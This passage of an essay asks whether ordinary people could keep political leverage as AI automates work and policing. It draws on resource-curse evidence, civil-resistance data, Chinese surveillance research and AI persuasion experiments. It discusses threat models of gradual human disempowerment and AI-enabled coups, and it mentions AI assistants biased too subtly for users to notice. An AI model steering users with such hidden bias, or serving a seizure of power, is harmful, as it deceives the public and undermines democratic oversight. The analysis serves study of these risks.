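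The other difficulty is that a campaign can take longer than most movements last. Maar quotes the historian E. P. Thompson's remark that most social movements last about six years. The campaign against the trusts survived for forty years only because the Populists took over from the Grange and the Progressives from the Populists. Campaigners over GM crops and copyright finished much sooner, but they were asking governments to refuse something, while the farmers wanted institutions that could go on checking the railways and trusts. The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil 44 years after the Grange began.

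## Would ordinary people keep enough leverage to matter?

The farmers who took on the railways had leverage because the railways wanted to carry their grain and politicians wanted their votes. The most pessimistic writers on AI imagine a public with neither kind of leverage. In their scenario, people notice the shift of power, understand it, care about it and organise, but still lose because those in charge no longer need anything from them.

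### How rulers could stop needing people

People influence governments and companies deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people also have influence simply because institutions can't run without them. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has a practical reason to educate them and keep most of them reasonably content. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

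AI could end governments' dependence on ordinary people one role at a time. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of American output for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, that money would go mainly to the owners of AI systems, and the state would tax them instead of workers. Software would replace officials who now use their own judgement when applying the law. Robots would replace the police and soldiers who can refuse an order or stand aside while a crowd overthrows the government.

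Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025 and might cost less than $1 an hour once factories make them in large numbers. Robots would also have to become far more capable before they could replace a soldier or a plumber. Forethought points out that a new ruler could then replace even the allies who helped with the coup.

Elections could continue even if ordinary people lost their leverage. In 80,000 Hours' interview, Hadshar describes a possible future America in which party insiders pick candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the most generous state payments wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and most people don't mind because they are getting richer. Hadshar does not expect anyone to abolish the vote, but she asks what would stop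 a government from cancelling an election if that no longer hurt the economy.

Taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could make the political problem worse. Citizens would lose their economic influence over the state while becoming financially dependent on it. Unlike workers, who can strike, people living on government payments would have no labor to withhold, and the government could stop paying them.

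### Do rulers share power because they need people?

History supports this premise only in part, because being needed helps workers only if they can refuse to work, and rulers can force them. After the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, labour was scarce everywhere. Peasants in much of western Europe won higher wages and more freedom, but over the following centuries many landlords in eastern Europe tied peasants more tightly to the land.

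Some states have also let people they did not need much gain or keep power. Pensioners are the most familiar example, and a difficult case for Harari. India gave every adult the vote in 1950, when most Indians were poor and very few paid income tax. The United States stopped conscripting soldiers in 1973, and its armed forces have since shrunk from more than two million people to about 1.3 million, but no citizen lost the vote as a result.

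A pessimist can reply that these people all live among workers and taxpayers, whom the state still needs. No democracy has yet had to support its whole population the way it supports pensioners, so nobody has seen how it would treat people then. Hadshar accepts that people also value equal political rights for their own sake, but she doesn't think this is enough protection, because only a minority of the world's people live in democracies and she expects AI to make beliefs change faster and less predictably.

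### What oil states show

The closest thing to a test comes from countries that depend on oil or minerals. Economists use the term "resource curse" for cases where such countries grow more slowly, and treat their people worse, than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to have a similar effect. A government that depends on oil money gains little by building schools, because educated citizens don't produce more oil. Likewise, a government that depends on taxes from AI companies would gain little by educating people whom no employer wants.

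Oil money does not always lead to neglect, however. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had a long-serving autocrat. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine quote these figures in *The Intelligence Curse* from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that oil-rich autocrats spend on the public when they fear revolt. Oman's rulers fought a rebellion in the south until the mid-1970s.

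Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could spot most plots early and use drones against an uprising. A ruler who gave way once could also return to repression later. Oman's people became much healthier but did not gain the power to remove the sultan.

Norway has oil and has remained a democracy. One explanation is that it had strong institutions before it found oil, and another is that it depends on oil less than the Gulf states do.

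| Country | Rough share of state revenue from oil or minerals | How its people have fared |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 30% | Democracy, with a national fund worth over $300,000 per person |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 33% | About 73.5% living on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | 75% | High incomes, but no national elections |
| Equatorial Guinea | 90% | Most people very poor, with one family controlling the oil money |

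Norway and the Congo depend on their resources to about the same extent, so the share of revenue can't explain the difference between them. This supports the explanation based on institutions, as does the example of Alaska. For decades, oil supplied most of the money that Alaska's legislature could freely spend, and the state abolished its income tax in 1980, yet it still holds competitive elections. Alaska is a weaker example than a country would be, because Alaskans also pay federal taxes and live under a federal constitution. The resource curse itself is also disputed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over very long periods and found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them less democratic.

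But all of these states still needed workers, soldiers and officials, even if they hired many of them from abroad. Oil wealth therefore shows what happens when a government stops needing its citizens' taxes, which a strong democracy seems able to survive, but not what would happen if a government stopped needing people altogether.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. If other taxes stayed the same, corporate taxes would have to grow to about 3.3 times their size to supply 30% of revenue, and to 23 times to supply 75%. If other taxes fell by half because people earned less, corporate taxes would have to grow to about 1.6 and 11.5 times their size. Governments publish their accounts, so voters could see a shift toward corporate taxes coming more easily than a secret agreement between a company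 and an army.

### What crowds can still do

People who can't get their way through elections have sometimes removed governments by refusing to cooperate. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. It reported that 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Unarmed movements attract more people, including soldiers' friends and relatives, and soldiers are more likely to hesitate or change sides.

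Chenoweth later noticed that every campaign in the data with active participation from at least 3.5% of the population at its peak had succeeded. Activists turned this into the 3.5% rule. In the United States, 3.5% is about 12 million people. The protests against President Trump in October 2025 reportedly drew 7 million, and marches about AI have drawn a few hundred.

In a 2020 paper Chenoweth warned against treating 3.5% as a law. The figure describes past campaigns to replace governments and is weak evidence about campaigns to change a policy. Most successful movements never reached it, and a crowd that gathers without much organisation may not have the same effect. Chenoweth had also found two campaigns that passed 3.5% and failed, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011 to 2014.

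Bahrain is the more worrying exception for this argument. More than 6% of the population joined the protests, but the government got most of its income from oil, had recruited many of its security forces abroad, and brought in troops from neighbouring monarchies. So the protesters could not cut off much of the state's income. They also had few friends or relatives among the men sent to disperse them, and protesters facing robots would have none.

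Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, an interview with Chenoweth, puts the success rate at about 50% over the century Chenoweth's book covered and 33% in the eight years to 2017. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* reports a rate below 34% since 2010, and 8% for violent revolutions. Nonviolent campaigns now succeed about four times as often as violent ones, up from about twice as often, because the success rate of violent campaigns has fallen proportionally more. The average movement attracted about 2% of the population in the 1980s and 2.7% in the 1990s, but 1.3% in later years.

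Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, blames the decline in nonviolent movements' success on both cleverer governments and changes in the movements themselves, which have come to rely more on large demonstrations and social media than on strikes and patient organising. Chenoweth thought the pandemic might help by forcing activists back to building relationships and planning. This explanation is more hopeful than one that blames only technology, because movements can correct their own mistakes. The decline also began before governments had anything like the AI that Forethought describes.

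Governments may already be more willing to kill protesters. Peace Science Digest reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006. But between 1955 and 2013, only 23% of unarmed movements suffered mass killings, compared with 68% of violent ones. This is probably partly because soldiers dislike killing unarmed people, a restraint that the designers of a military robot could include or leave out.

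### Does surveillance stop protest?

The best evidence on AI and protest comes from China. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined news records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest in their area.

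To test whether this worked, they used the weather, which affects how many people protest but has nothing to do with what a government buys. The same weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in places that had bought little. Buying AI for political control also helped to build the industry that supplied it. Companies that won these contracts produced about 49% more software over the next two years and became more likely to export.

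The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't estimate the effect on unrest precisely. Places that buy many cameras may also hire more police or train them better, and a comparison using the weather can't fully separate the cameras' effect from the effect of policing. But the finding fits with Chinese censors' focus on preventing gatherings.

Protest can still work under heavy surveillance. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against covid lockdowns. Police later traced some of the protesters, but within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions. The cost of the lockdowns and the spread of the virus had also put pressure on the government, so the protests may have mattered less than they seemed to. But the government was under pressure partly because, even with its surveillance, it needed people to go back to work, and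 full automation would remove that need.

### Would people still object?

Rulers would not need to suppress anyone who could be persuaded, distracted or paid to accept the change. Hadshar imagines voters who have relationships with AI systems and care most about whether those systems should have rights. People who become rich because of AI may not mind that their children will have no political power.

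Persuasion is the easiest of these to study. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with AI models, and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. With this training, a small model that anyone can download could match a leading commercial one, so the ability to persuade may not be limited to a few companies.

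Newer evidence suggests that AI can persuade people better than skilled humans can. In June 2026 a team that again included Hackenburg, from Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published the preprint "AI systems out-persuade expert humans". The AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people can agree with a chatbot just to be polite, but donating costs them money.

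Chatbots may persuade voters less than they persuade people in experiments, because voters haven't agreed to take part and can close the window, and because in an election the other side has chatbots too. Persuasion would be more dangerous if most people relied on one or two companies' assistants for their news and advice. Qureshi objected that people already distrust AI and would be unlikely to believe what ChatGPT says about OpenAI. Hadshar replied that people learned to trust much of what they read on the internet, and may need AI to keep up with events. She worries more about a bias too slight for people to notice than about absurd propaganda, which might put them off AI altogether.

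### Rivals and early rules

Hadshar expects powerful people to fight hard against losing their position to a smaller group if they see it happening, but she isn't sure they would see it. She points out that elites are still divided about whether to worry about human extinction, which would be bad for all of them. The leading AI companies and the American government are already trying to get ahead of their rivals, though this encourages the rivals to race. The leaders could also offer other rich people a share of the gains in return for not interfering.

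Foreign rivals can also help bring down a regime. Nazi Germany fell because other countries conquered it, and the Soviet Union fell partly because it couldn't keep up with its rivals. Hadshar worries that a single world power would face no such competition, or that several powers might use AI to enforce a permanent agreement to divide the world. Both possibilities are more speculative than the rest of the argument.

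Forethought proposes agreeing on rules before anyone knows who would win. A president, a general and a chief executive each have a reason to accept limits on all three while any of them might lose. Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but some, such as legislative oversight, are beyond one person's control.

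People could also secure a share of the wealth while their votes still count. Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put part of the state's oil money into a permanent fund, and since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, so each resident received about $1,000 instead of about $2,000, and the state supreme court upheld the veto. The constitution protected the fund but not the dividend, so a public that wants lasting income from AI would have to protect the payments as well as the ownership. But the cut remained an election issue. The governor gave up his campaign for re-election in October 2018, and the winner had promised larger dividends.

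### Can AI help the public instead?

AI could also make it easier for ordinary people to learn and organise. In Qureshi's account of the interview, Hadshar says that if AI tools help large numbers of people coordinate, the majority could become "much more powerful than it has been". The same tools could help people planning a coup, she adds, and governments and companies will probably have better ones.

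Several experiments suggest that people can learn from chatbots. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated in 2025 that about 13% of British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. In their experiments, talking to a chatbot taught people about as much as searching the internet, which is reassuring about accuracy but means the chatbot had no advantage over a tool people already had. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more success in 2024 with Americans who believed conspiracy theories. After a short conversation with a chatbot that answered their particular arguments, participants' belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months.

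AI can also help groups agree. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) had people in Britain discuss divisive issues in small groups, and trained a system to write statements that the whole group might accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which built the system and is one of the companies whose power the public might want to limit.

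The evidence on political action is thinner. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. The reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for GPT-3's emails. AI now lets anyone write a competent email in seconds, but it also lets a lobbyist send a million of them under other people's names. If legislators can't tell these from real constituents' emails, they may stop paying attention to any of them.

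There seems to be no good study of whether AI has helped citizens build a lasting organisation or win a campaign against a richer opponent. AI would be most useful for work that groups like Conserve Ohio now give to volunteer lawyers, such as drafting charter amendments or reading a developer's application. It does less about the free-rider problem, because even if AI makes letters easier to write, someone still has to attend the meeting.

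### How long the leverage might last

Workers may gain leverage before they lose it. If AI takes over office work while robots are still clumsy, Hadshar expects manual workers to become more valuable for a time. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. Workers would then be best placed to demand lasting protection while their wages were still rising, though they would feel the least need for it at that point.

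Estimates of when AI might surpass human experts vary widely. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought it might plausibly happen within five or ten years, that is, by 2030 or 2035. The survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites points to 2047 or 2116, depending on the wording of the question. After the 2026 midterms, Americans can expect one more national election before April 2030, four before April 2035, ten before 2047, and more than forty before 2116.

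Public opinion can change within a few years, as it did on data centres between 2023 and 2026, and state law can change as quickly. California enacted a frontier AI law in September 2025, about 19 months after its first major bill on the subject, though the law was weaker than the bill. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, more than three years after it was proposed in April 2021. In the four years after ChatGPT appeared, Congress passed no law limiting what the developers of the most capable models may do.

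Even if the date is 2030, the public has time to block local projects and to make companies disclose more about their models. Deciding who owns the gains from AI would probably take longer. The campaign against the railways and trusts took about forty years, and the public has about half that time if the date is 2047.

Soldiers could lose their leverage at a different time from workers. Armies usually buy new technology slowly, but Hadshar fears a long delay followed by a rush during a crisis, before officials have learned to check the systems properly. A rule about who may command military robots would require little change now, while hardly any exist. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, so even on the shortest of these forecasts it should have three or four chances to include such a rule.
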